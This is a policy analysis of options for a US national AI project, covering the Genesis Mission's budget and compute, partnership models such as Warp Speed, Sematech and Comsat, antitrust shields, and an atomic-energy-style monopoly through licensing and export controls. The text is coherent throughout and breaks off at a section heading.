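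By November 2026 about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had promised $2.5 billion in computing time, model access and similar help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. It is unclear how many years the federal spending will be spread over. Microsoft's share of the industry help was $60 million (Burt 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*).

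Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027. A Senate draft offers about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. The department is running on last year's funding levels until 11 December. Gil told FedScoop that "we are limited by funding", and had told Axios in June that Congress also needed to write the mission into law (Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026)). Until it does, the next president can end Genesis by revoking the order.

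Some reports have accused Gil's office of taking money from other science to pay for Genesis. Gil disputed this in an interview (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The accusation is plausible in principle, since Genesis shares a budget with physics and chemistry research that members of Congress also want to protect.

The Genesis Mission has funded 297 projects, after a final round of awards in October described in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The largest of the first 278 is a three-year, $60 million effort to speed up the design and construction of nuclear plants. The funded teams usually keep ownership of their inventions, while the government gets the right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

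The second is an early version of the platform. In July, a month before the order's deadline for a working first version, officials showed a recorded demonstration. Users sign in once, pick a model and start work without a separate purchase (FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*). A recording is poor evidence of how well the system works for ordinary researchers.

The third is Lux, a supercomputer that opened at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in November. About half its time goes to Genesis and the rest to AMD, which makes its chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*. A bigger machine, Discovery, is due at Oak Ridge in 2028.

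Genesis isn't a national AI project, because the companies still build the general-purpose models and the government is their customer. Gil has complained that people focus too much on the AI, when "it's AI for something — for science, for engineering" (FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*).

The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission could become the start of a public AI developer. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the department has asked companies for ideas on AI for national security, and that its nuclear weapons agency is to work on classified AI. The department already has secure sites, scientific data and contracts that a president could use to set up a public developer, but it has no team that has trained a frontier model.

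### Computing power and electricity

Lux provides about 3.5 million node-hours a year, which implies roughly 400 nodes running continuously, or about 3,200 chips at eight per node. A company building a one-gigawatt data centre could install about 500,000 chips, if each needs two kilowatts including cooling and other equipment. Genesis's half of Lux is about 0.3% of that. Lux ranks 14th on the Top500 list of supercomputers, but the list measures high-precision scientific calculation and is a poor guide to how quickly a machine can train an AI model.

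A gigawatt of AI data centre costs roughly $50 billion to build and equip. The table compares possible sources of public money with that sum.

| Source of money | Amount | Share of one $50 billion data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft for Genesis, fiscal 2027 | about $0.5 billion | 1% |
| Federal commitments to Genesis | more than $5 billion | 10% |
| A bond limit like the TVA's | $30 billion | 60% |
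| One year at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP | about $120 billion | 240% |

Genesis would have to grow enormously to train a frontier model on its own machines. A project given the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project could afford two data centres of the size needed in its first year. Congress could therefore fund one if it wanted to badly enough, but it would have to approve similar sums again as the chips aged.

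Electricity might take longer to arrange than money. New data centres in some places wait up to seven years for a grid connection, according to the Alexander Hamilton Society's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay by Benson Pham, a recent politics graduate. The government already owns large secure sites with power lines, and in 2025 the Energy Department chose four of them, including Oak Ridge, for AI data centres that private companies would build. It could keep one for the public body. The government could also draw on the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which has about 38 gigawatts of generating capacity. A one-gigawatt data centre would need less than 3% of that. But the TVA already has to meet fast-growing demand, including from xAI's data centre in Memphis, so other customers might have to wait.

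### Staff and time

The Energy Department has many scientists. Ten of its laboratories employ a record 28,445 people, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission*. Many know how to run very large computers, and some train AI models for research. But frontier developers rely on a different group, made up of engineers who can keep a training run going across huge numbers of chips and researchers who know from experience which methods fail.

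Hiring researchers would cost little compared with the machines. A thousand researchers at an average of $1 million each would cost $1 billion a year, or 2% of the price of one data centre. But $1 million is about five times the top of the main civil-service scale, so a government corporation or contractor-run laboratory could pay it more easily than an ordinary agency. Even that salary might not be enough, since some researchers would earn much more at a company and could publish more freely at a university.

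Another problem is the time it takes to build. The Energy Department has traditionally planned its supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD now release new AI chips every year, as Poneman, in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, pointed out in 2024. The department can move faster, as it did with Lux. It announced the machine with AMD in October 2025, and Lux opened 13 months later, though officials had hoped for early 2026. The department gained that speed partly by sharing the machine with AMD.

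Suppose Congress passed a founding law in mid-2027 with Trump's agreement. Choosing a site, connecting power and installing chips would take at least 18 months, and training and testing a model would take several more. The first serious model would probably arrive in 2029 or 2030. Trump would have left office by then, and his successor could have different plans for it.

### Proposals for public AI and the problem of starting late

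Some advocates want public AI for reasons other than winning a race. In a 2024 paper for Vanderbilt University, *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argued that the government should own some of its AI systems and employ people who can build them, because security agencies would otherwise depend on a few companies whose interests differ from the public's. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has strengthened that argument. Schneier and Sanders's plan to turn failed developers into public laboratories and utilities would save the government from starting from nothing, but it would work only if the companies failed first.

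Pham wants the government to help others build AI. His National AGI Consortium would share computing power and speed up electricity connections, but he would bar it from developing its own AGI products. He thinks Genesis can't fill this role because it gives companies no way to build at scale. He overstates the problem, given the companies' $2.5 billion contribution, but he is right that Genesis wasn't designed to finance a national network of data centres and power lines.

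Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, made the main objection to a public developer, although he wants the Energy Department to do more in AI. He wrote that companies already have the leading researchers, the intellectual property and most of the investment. He would have the department's laboratories support several competing companies and protect their secrets, much as the Idaho laboratory does for rival designers of nuclear reactors.

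Switzerland offers a small test of what public institutions can do alone. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model they had trained on about 4,000 Nvidia chips, not many more than Lux has. Apertus was useful to researchers who wanted to inspect how it was made. It performed about as well as some open models that companies had released a year or more earlier, which was respectable for a public project but well short of the best commercial systems.

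How much a delay matters depends on what the government wants the model for. A model a year behind the frontier could still summarise intelligence reports, search tax records or help engineers maintain old weapons, and the government could run it without asking a company's permission. But if the government is racing China or the developers themselves, a model that far behind might not be good enough. The gap could also widen if companies succeed in automating their own research.

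Late starters can catch up, though. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by early 2025 its model was competitive with the leading companies' models on several public tests. It installed its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in about four months, partly by using gas turbines while it waited for grid power. A public developer with enough money could buy the same chips and turbines. But Musk could approve the spending and salaries himself, while a federal director would need Congress to allow both. The leading companies are also spending far more now than when xAI began.

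## How could a partnership with the companies be arranged?

A partnership would give the government a team that already knows how to train frontier models, which a new public developer would lack. How far officials could direct that team would depend on the agreement, and the agreements in place in late 2026 give them very little say. Partnerships on satellites, chips and vaccines offer stronger precedents, but the companies involved needed the government more than AI developers do now.

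### Six kinds of agreement

The table lists the arrangements from least to most government direction. The order is rough, because a tightly written purchase contract can give officials more say than a loosely written company charter.

| Instrument | What binds the company | What officials can direct | Who usually owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Mostly its reputation | Nothing | The company |
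| Purchase contract | Contract law | What it delivers | The company, with a licence for the government |
| Advance purchase guarantee | Payment only on success | The specification and quantity | The company |
| Other transaction agreement | A negotiated contract, often with staged payments | The prototype and its milestones | Whoever the agreement names |
| Joint research consortium | Membership terms and matching funds | Part of the shared research | The consortium or its members |
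| Mixed company | A charter from Congress | Whatever the charter allows | The mixed company |

Under most federal research contracts, the company keeps its inventions and the government gets a free licence to use them. An AI contract would also need to settle who can hold a copy of the model weights, who can retrain them, and what happens to them when the contract ends. If the government only buys access through a company's servers, it loses the use of the model when it stops paying.

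An other transaction agreement is a federal research or prototype contract that is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. Congress first gave NASA the power to make these agreements in 1958. The Pentagon now uses them for prototypes, and it can order production without holding another competition if it chose the company competitively and the prototype worked. The two sides can negotiate almost everything, including who owns the results. This flexibility attracts companies that dislike federal accounting rules, but the government gets only the rights its negotiators ask for. A president with enough money and a willing developer could use such an agreement to have a model trained to officials' specifications without a new statute.

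### The White House Accord

The best-known current arrangement is also the weakest. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company committed to four layers of oversight:

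- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks, and that stop it from breaking into computer systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

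The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Federal officials have no role in any of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can presumably pick its own auditor and method. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

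The accord has no penalties, but Arnold & Porter warn that regulators or private parties could sue a company for deceptive practices if it ignored the accord. They also warn that the securities regulator could act if a public company's broken commitment amounted to a material misrepresentation. The second risk now applies to Anthropic, which listed its shares in November. Such cases would punish a company for misleading people, but they wouldn't let an official choose its next training run.

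Developers face more pressure to join the administration's other voluntary scheme. Under Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, they may give agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). But that same month the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Developers will consider this when deciding whether to volunteer their next models. However, officials have applied this pressure only to releases and haven't used it to direct research.

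### The Pentagon's 2025 contracts

In June 2025 the Pentagon signed an "other transaction" agreement with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for combat and office work. It committed about $2 million at signing. Anthropic, Google and xAI received awards with the same ceiling in July. The combined maximum of $800 million is about 0.1% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026, so no developer would reorganise its research to earn it.

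Developers will adapt a model for the government when they agree with the purpose. Anthropic built Claude Gov, a version tuned for national security work with fewer restrictions than the civilian model, according to Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*. A dispute began when the Pentagon wanted new terms partway through. Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reported that by late February 2026 Anthropic was the only company among its peers not supplying a new internal military network.

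Officials evidently had no right under the 2025 agreement to override Anthropic's last two restrictions, since they threatened to use other laws and then stopped buying. A government planning a longer partnership would want to settle permitted uses and retraining before signing, while it can still choose another developer.

### Operation Warp Speed

A purchase guarantee moves some risk from the company to the government. The Trump administration used guarantees on a large scale in Operation Warp Speed, the Covid vaccine programme it announced on 15 May 2020. Officials backed six vaccine candidates at once and paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. The vaccine contracts totalled more than $10 billion.

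Moderna took public money at every stage, including up to $955 million for development and another $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Pfizer declined federal research money because its chief executive, Albert Bourla, wanted to spare his scientists the bureaucracy. But it accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Its German partner, BioNTech, took research money from its own government.

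Regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020, less than seven months after the programme's launch, and Moderna's a week later. Officials had aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but the companies had released about 64 million by the end of that month. Backing six vaccines also meant supporting some that succeeded late or not at all.

The companies kept the rights to their vaccines. Moderna later argued with the National Institutes of Health over who had invented an important part of its vaccine, because federal scientists had worked on it too. An AI project would have more disputes of this kind if government researchers worked alongside a developer's staff.

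Purchase guarantees suit AI best when officials can define success in advance. For example, the government could promise $5 billion for a system that finds flaws in military software, and pay nothing if it failed the test. But AI has no equivalent of the regulator whose approval settled whether a vaccine worked. Pfizer's choice also shows that a company with its own money can take the order and refuse any terms that would let officials see or steer the research.

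### Sematech

If the government wanted several developers to work together, it could copy Sematech, a research consortium that 14 American chip companies formed in 1987 because they were falling behind Japanese competitors. The Pentagon contributed about $100 million a year. The companies contributed at least as much and sent engineers to a shared plant in Austin, Texas. Sematech could develop manufacturing methods but could not sell chips.

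Sematech's members were reluctant to share their best production methods with one another, so it shifted towards improving the equipment they all bought from suppliers. American chipmakers recovered during the 1990s, but it is hard to say how much of that was due to Sematech, since Japanese companies ran into trouble of their own. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that joining cut members' total research spending by roughly $300 million a year. This suggests that Sematech saved them from duplicating work, and that they might have paid for it without the Pentagon's money.

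AI developers would probably behave the same way. They might share work on chip reliability, security or safety testing, which would benefit them all. They would be much less willing to share the training methods that make one company's model better than another's, and a national project would need those methods most.

### The antitrust problem

Rivals that pool research also risk breaking the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google combined their chips for one enormous training run. A court might accept this if none of them could carry out the run alone. The court would be far more suspicious if they also agreed not to train competing models, because customers would then have fewer models to choose from.

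Sematech's antitrust protection was weaker than the exemption people often say it had. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 required courts to weigh a joint venture's benefits against its harms, and limited damages against registered ventures to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law only partly protects AI developers that agree to slow down together, since a court could treat such a deal as a limit on output or innovation.

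Amodei asked in September for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover some conversations about safety. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. The department can also review a proposed collaboration in advance, but private plaintiffs could still sue, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reported that at least one lawsuit already accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow AI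 down.

Senators got a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies into the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Lawmakers were still negotiating the final text at the end of November, and it is unclear whether any version of the exemption will survive.

The government can avoid much of this problem by dealing with each company separately. If the Pentagon hires one developer to train a model and another to test it, the two companies don't have to agree on anything with each other. An exemption matters more if officials want the rivals to plan research together or divide the work.

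### The shield under section 708

The strongest existing protection comes from section 708 of the Defense Production Act, one of the permanent parts of the law. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under a government-sponsored "voluntary agreement". Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* sets out most of the process, which for AI would look something like this:

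1. The president finds that some condition may threaten national defence and authorises an agency, such as the Pentagon, to sponsor an agreement.
2. The agency consults the industry and announces its meetings. These are open to the public unless national defence or confidentiality requires otherwise.
3. The agency drafts the agreement, or a more detailed plan of action under it, with the Department of Homeland Security and antitrust officials.
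4. The attorney general consults the chair of the Federal Trade Commission. He must then find that the agreement is necessary for a defence objective and that no less restrictive arrangement could reasonably achieve it.
5. The government normally publishes the agreement, and the companies can then begin. The attorney general reports on it to Congress and the president every year.

The protection covers only conduct that follows the agreement's terms and wasn't meant to break antitrust law. No court has published a decision on its limits.

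Trump has used section 708 for nuclear fuel and, in June 2026, for munitions. In *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026), Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's industrial policy chief, said the aim was to let suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude". The munitions effort took nine months to prepare, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. AI developers can release several new models in that time, and the president's June finding was only the first of the five steps.

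An agreement to pool chips for a military model would fit the law fairly well. An agreement to slow down would be harder to justify, though officials could argue that an uncontrolled AI system threatens national defence. Ferguson might also be an obstacle. The attorney general must consult him, and *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. His objection was to companies that want protection from competitors, so he might take a different view of a project the president had requested.

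### Comsat

Congress could go further and create a new company for the partnership. It chartered Comsat in the Communications Satellite Act of 1962 to run a commercial satellite network. Telephone and telegraph companies could own up to half the shares, and the public could buy the rest. Comsat raised $200 million by selling shares in June 1964. AT&T bought about 29% of the company, and the government bought no shares.

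Comsat had 15 directors. The telephone and telegraph companies elected six, the other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three with the Senate's consent. The president's three could report problems and argue for the public interest, but they couldn't outvote either group of six. The government had more influence through the law. NASA launched the satellites for a fee, regulators controlled Comsat's rates, and the State Department could start a process to make Comsat open a link to a particular country.

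A group of liberal senators filibustered the bill to create Comsat because they thought it gave AT&T the benefit of research that taxpayers had funded. The Senate voted to end the debate, which it hadn't done on any bill since 1927. The liberal senators also had a point about AT&T's incentives, since the company owned undersea cables that satellites would compete with. But Comsat launched its first satellite in April 1965, less than three years after the act, and AT&T sold its stake in the early 1970s.

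An AI version could let developers hold half the shares in return for chips, staff and model weights. To make it a national project, Congress would have to give the government a majority of the board, rather than three directors out of 15, or let an official set the training plan. If the government's majority were permanent, the First Amendment would probably bind the company, as it does Amtrak.

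The developers would also need a reason to join. Comsat's investors needed NASA's rockets to reach orbit, but OpenAI and Google can already train models without federal help. Protection from antitrust lawsuits might therefore attract them more than money would.

### The 2025 memo and the proposal to include allies

The Special Competitive Studies Project is a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, founded to study technological competition with China. In January 2025 it addressed a memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, calling for several national AGI programmes in parallel. One would put a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, run by a general and overseen by the White House's AI adviser. The memo also recommends a six-month steering committee modelled on the wartime National Defense Research Committee, and an infrastructure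 bank that could lend to projects, guarantee their debts or buy shares in them.

Warp Speed, which the memo cites as the model for putting a general in charge, had two leaders. General Gustave Perna ran operations, and Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive, led the science. An AI project would need someone in Slaoui's position at least as much as a general.

The Special Competitive Studies Project's memo also claims that parallel programmes are affordable because AGI isn't purely a matter of hardware. That looks optimistic now that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion. The memo offers a way to organise the government's side of a partnership but contains no terms for dealing with the companies. Under the heading of nationalisation, it asks only that the government "clarify" its own role and theirs.

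Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a public-private partnership in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024, posted publicly in 2025). The United States would lead it with allies such as Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States and train one frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for a bigger model. Washington would make the final decisions after consulting the others, and its security agencies would protect the site.

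Belfield thinks a partnership is much likelier than nationalisation, for several reasons:

- Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and taking them for less would bring fierce legal and political opposition.
- The federal government has had little interest in large nationalisations for decades and little practice at running them.
- Investors already expect to profit from AI, so officials would rather add that private money to the project than replace it.
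- The Defense Production Act is built around putting government orders first and gives officials little power to run a company.
- Much of the stock market's value depends on AI profits, and so does much of the pay at AI companies. A takeover that removed those profits could hurt both.

His argument about price has held up well, given what OpenAI and Anthropic are now worth. His argument for sharing costs looks weaker now. He expected that a company would have to stake its survival on a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars, but the largest technology companies are already investing on that scale and may not need allied governments' money for some time.

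The most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, and Belfield thinks these allies could use that dependence to insist on a place in the project. He ranks an allied project above both private and purely national ones for legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, but last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

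*An international project to develop AGI*, a work-in-progress note from Forethought, proposes giving allies formal votes. It borrows from Intelsat, the international satellite body that Comsat managed in its early years. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough for ordinary decisions, but choosing which company trains the model or when to deploy it would require two-thirds of the votes. A company would do the work under contract, but the project would own the model, and companies that bought shares would receive profits without votes. The companies would therefore have much less power than the carriers had in Comsat. The United States also could not deploy the model without its allies' agreement, so the project would be only partly an American national one.

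### Weak control, favoured companies and easy exits

Most partnerships arguably leave the public with little control. A contract gives officials only the powers it lists, and they may not know enough to use them. To direct a project, the government would need the right to approve training plans, reserve computing capacity, inspect results and keep a working copy of the model's weights. It would also need staff who could judge the company's work, as NASA's engineers could judge the work of its contractors.

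A president can use personal influence over a company without needing shares, a contract or a seat on the board, and this influence is hard for Congress or the public to check. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its directors. Several Democratic senators have demanded to know why the president intervened, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

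A partnership could also help the largest companies keep their lead. Only a handful of developers could bid for frontier work, and each award would make the winner harder to catch. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that smaller developers were already complaining about being left out of private discussions between the White House and the leading companies. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to letting a few companies with shared commercial interests write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Sematech drew similar criticism from smaller chipmakers, who thought taxpayers were subsidising their bigger rivals. Open competition for each contract would help somewhat, but it wouldn't increase the number of qualified bidders.

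Companies can also leave a partnership, as three of Sematech's 14 founders did in the early 1990s. An AI developer that left would take its researchers with it, and possibly the only complete copy of the model. To protect itself, the government could pay in stages, keep a copy of the weights in a secure facility, and insist on a licence that continues after the contract ends. But each added protection will make a company with other customers less willing to sign.

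Belfield sees the right to withdraw partly as a safeguard, because the government would have to persuade most of its partners to stay and would find it harder to misuse the system. That is an advantage for anyone worried about concentrated power, but it also means officials couldn't count on a developer to follow an order that badly hurt its business.

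## How could a national project absorb or shut out other developers?

Creating a national project would not by itself stop anyone else from building AI. The government could offer other developers chips, money and protection if they joined, but it would probably need a new law to shut out those that refused. Congress created a near-total government monopoly on atomic energy in 1946, and parts of that law would work well for controlling chips and large data centres, but much less well for controlling widely known training methods, foreign developers and models that anyone can already download.

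NASA never had this kind of monopoly. It undercut private launch companies with low prices for Space Shuttle launches, but it couldn't forbid them to fly. In September 1982 Space Services, a small Texas company, launched its own rocket from an island off the Texas coast. One of the approvals it needed was an arms export licence, because officials treated a rocket leaving American territory as an export. Two years later Congress passed a dedicated licensing law for private launches.

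### The atomic monopoly

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) made the new Atomic Energy Commission the only lawful owner of any plant that could produce enough fissionable material for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission also owned all the enriched uranium and plutonium in the country, including any produced later, and could extend its ownership to other materials. Companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to transfer what they had mined.

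Some private work continued. Contractors ran the government's plants, and universities and companies could own research facilities too small to make a bomb's worth of material. The Commission had to supply researchers with small amounts of this material. Commercial uses needed a licence, which the Commission could grant only after reporting on the new use to Congress and waiting 90 days. It also had to refuse or restrict licences that might help a private monopoly.

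The act's secrecy rules were stranger, because ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and these rules also covered private work. The act defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication was safe. Such data was secret from the moment it existed, so a physicist who worked out a bomb design alone at home would have created a secret. Anyone who disclosed restricted data could get ten years in prison if they had reason to believe it would help a foreign country, and could be sentenced to death if they meant to injure the United States.

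Congress also revoked patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and banned new patents on them. Inventors had to report such inventions to the Commission and could claim compensation.

### Why Congress let companies in

The government's monopoly on atomic energy lasted eight years. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, describes pressure to loosen it from inside and outside the government. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, complained after he resigned that the American atomic industry was at least as completely state-owned as any Soviet industry. Electricity and chemical companies wanted to build reactors, and from 1951 the Commission let some of them study secret designs.

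Foreign competition and cost also mattered. The United States had plenty of coal and oil, but members of Congress feared that other countries would turn to the Soviet Union if it developed nuclear power first. In his *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Eisenhower (1954) said the act would eventually spare taxpayers the enormous cost of the commercial side of atomic energy.

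The 1954 law let companies own reactors under licence. The government kept the restricted-data rules and its monopoly on weapons, and it owned the reactor fuel until 1964, according to *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*, an encyclopedia entry. The law that ended this ownership in 1964 preserved the government's power to regulate the material, according to a note reprinted by CustomsMobile.

The monopoly had also given some companies an advantage over others. The Department of Justice (1957) observed that contractors had gained access to restricted data and built scientific staffs while everyone else was shut out. To limit this head start, Congress required companies to license certain patents to competitors for five years. An AI project that relied on one or two developers would create a similar problem when it ended. Patent licences would do less to solve that problem because AI developers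 rely mainly on trade secrets.

### What would carry over to AI

| Control in the 1946 act | Closest AI version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Public ownership of production plants | Public ownership of the largest AI data centres | Companies already own them |
| Public ownership of fissionable material | Public ownership of the most capable models' weights | Weights are easy to copy and hide |
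| Licences to transfer uranium | Licences to buy or resell advanced chips | Companies already have huge numbers of chips |
| Restricted data | Secrecy for training methods | Thousands of people know them, and free-speech law may protect publication |
| Limits on patents | The same limits for AI inventions | Developers can keep inventions secret without a patent |

Chips are the input best suited to government control because they are physical objects, only a few companies design or make the most advanced ones, and a frontier training run needs a great many of them. Congress could require a licence for each large sale and make owners report where their chips are.

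But it would be hard to decide how many chips a private laboratory could keep. The computing power needed to train a given AI model falls as methods improve, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes only modestly with better designs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that people learn from far less data than current AI systems, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible. A cluster that looked harmless when Congress passed the law might be enough to train a dangerous model five years later. Officials would therefore need the power to lower the limit, much as the Commission could add new materials.

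The bigger difference is that the government already owned the bomb plants in 1946, so Congress was mostly preventing future competitors. To create an AI monopoly, the government would have to close or take over some of the country's most valuable companies, and their shareholders and customers would object.

### Persuading developers to join

The government may not need to force every developer into a central project. Barnett and Scher list several reasons companies might join voluntarily, including payment, help with security, extra computing power and data, less bureaucracy, and patriotism.

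These incentives would appeal most to the companies that a project needs least. A small developer that can't afford a large data centre might accept government direction in return for using one. Google designs its own chips and has plenty of money, so it would gain much less and give up more. All developers would be interested in help against foreign spies, but they could reasonably ask why they had to give up control of their research to get it. Legal protection might be more persuasive, especially an antitrust defence under section 708 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) or indemnity for unusually dangerous work, because companies can't get either elsewhere.

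Officials could also hire researchers away from companies that refused. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites Project Overcast, which brought German rocket scientists to the United States after the Second World War, as a precedent for paying experts well to work for a state. The comparison is somewhat loose, because American AI researchers have many good alternatives, while those scientists came from a defeated country and had few.

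In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A national project could ask it to honour that promise. But OpenAI would decide whether the project qualified, and investors have since put a great deal of money into the company on the assumption that it will keep competing.

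A credible threat of exclusion would probably give developers a stronger reason to join than any of these offers. A developer that expected Congress to ban outside training runs within a year would want to join early, while it could still negotiate good terms.

### A licensing law

Congress could exclude competitors most directly by requiring a federal licence for large training runs and allowing licences only for members of the project. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares possible AI licences with federal approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. A reactor's owner has traditionally needed one permit to build it and another to run it. An AI developer might similarly need separate permits to train a model, publish its weights and sell access to it.

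Mark and Scher are interested in safety, and a safety licence doesn't create a monopoly by itself. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies any aircraft that meets its standards, whichever company built it. To protect a national project, Congress would have to cap the number of licences or let officials refuse a developer that met every safety standard, which would be much harder to defend politically than ordinary safety licensing. Mark and Scher think the major questions doctrine would require a new statute even for ordinary AI licensing, so an agency that tried to impose exclusive licensing under an old law would have an even weaker case.

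The administration came close to licensing with its June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 named institutions. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls this an "ad hoc licensing regime" and says it affects only models near the frontier.

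Even so, officials were deciding who could use a finished model, and they didn't stop Anthropic from training the next one. The commentary predicts that if courts prevented the government from controlling how people use advanced models, the government would try to stop companies from training them. That seems plausible, but stopping training would require more legal authority than the June restrictions did.

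### Secrecy orders and export controls

Congress has already given officials some power over private inventions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. Each order normally lasts a year, but officials can renew it. The inventor can seek compensation. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

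Patent secrecy orders would help a national project very little. A developer can avoid them by not applying for a patent, as many already do with their best training methods. A secrecy order also generally stops the owner from disclosing an invention but not from using it, so it might keep a new method from spreading to competitors, but it wouldn't close the company that invented it.

Export controls are stronger against foreign developers. The Commerce Department can restrict sales of American chips abroad, and in some cases sales of foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. It can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. If officials applied that rule strictly to training methods, a developer outside the project might have to remove many of its foreign researchers from its most important work. This could seriously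 damage the company without a formal ban, though the project would face the same problem unless officials exempted it.

The rules are less suited to a model that answers questions over the internet. Just Security notes that a foreign user might get controlled missile or radar designs from a public model without obtaining its weights. The nuclear secrecy rules could also apply to some models because of their answers. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* argues that a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may disclose restricted data, even if it pieces the answer together from public sources. Officials could use this argument to demand safeguards on nuclear questions, but it would be a weak excuse for shutting down a general-purpose AI developer.

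### Whether chip allocation could end outside training

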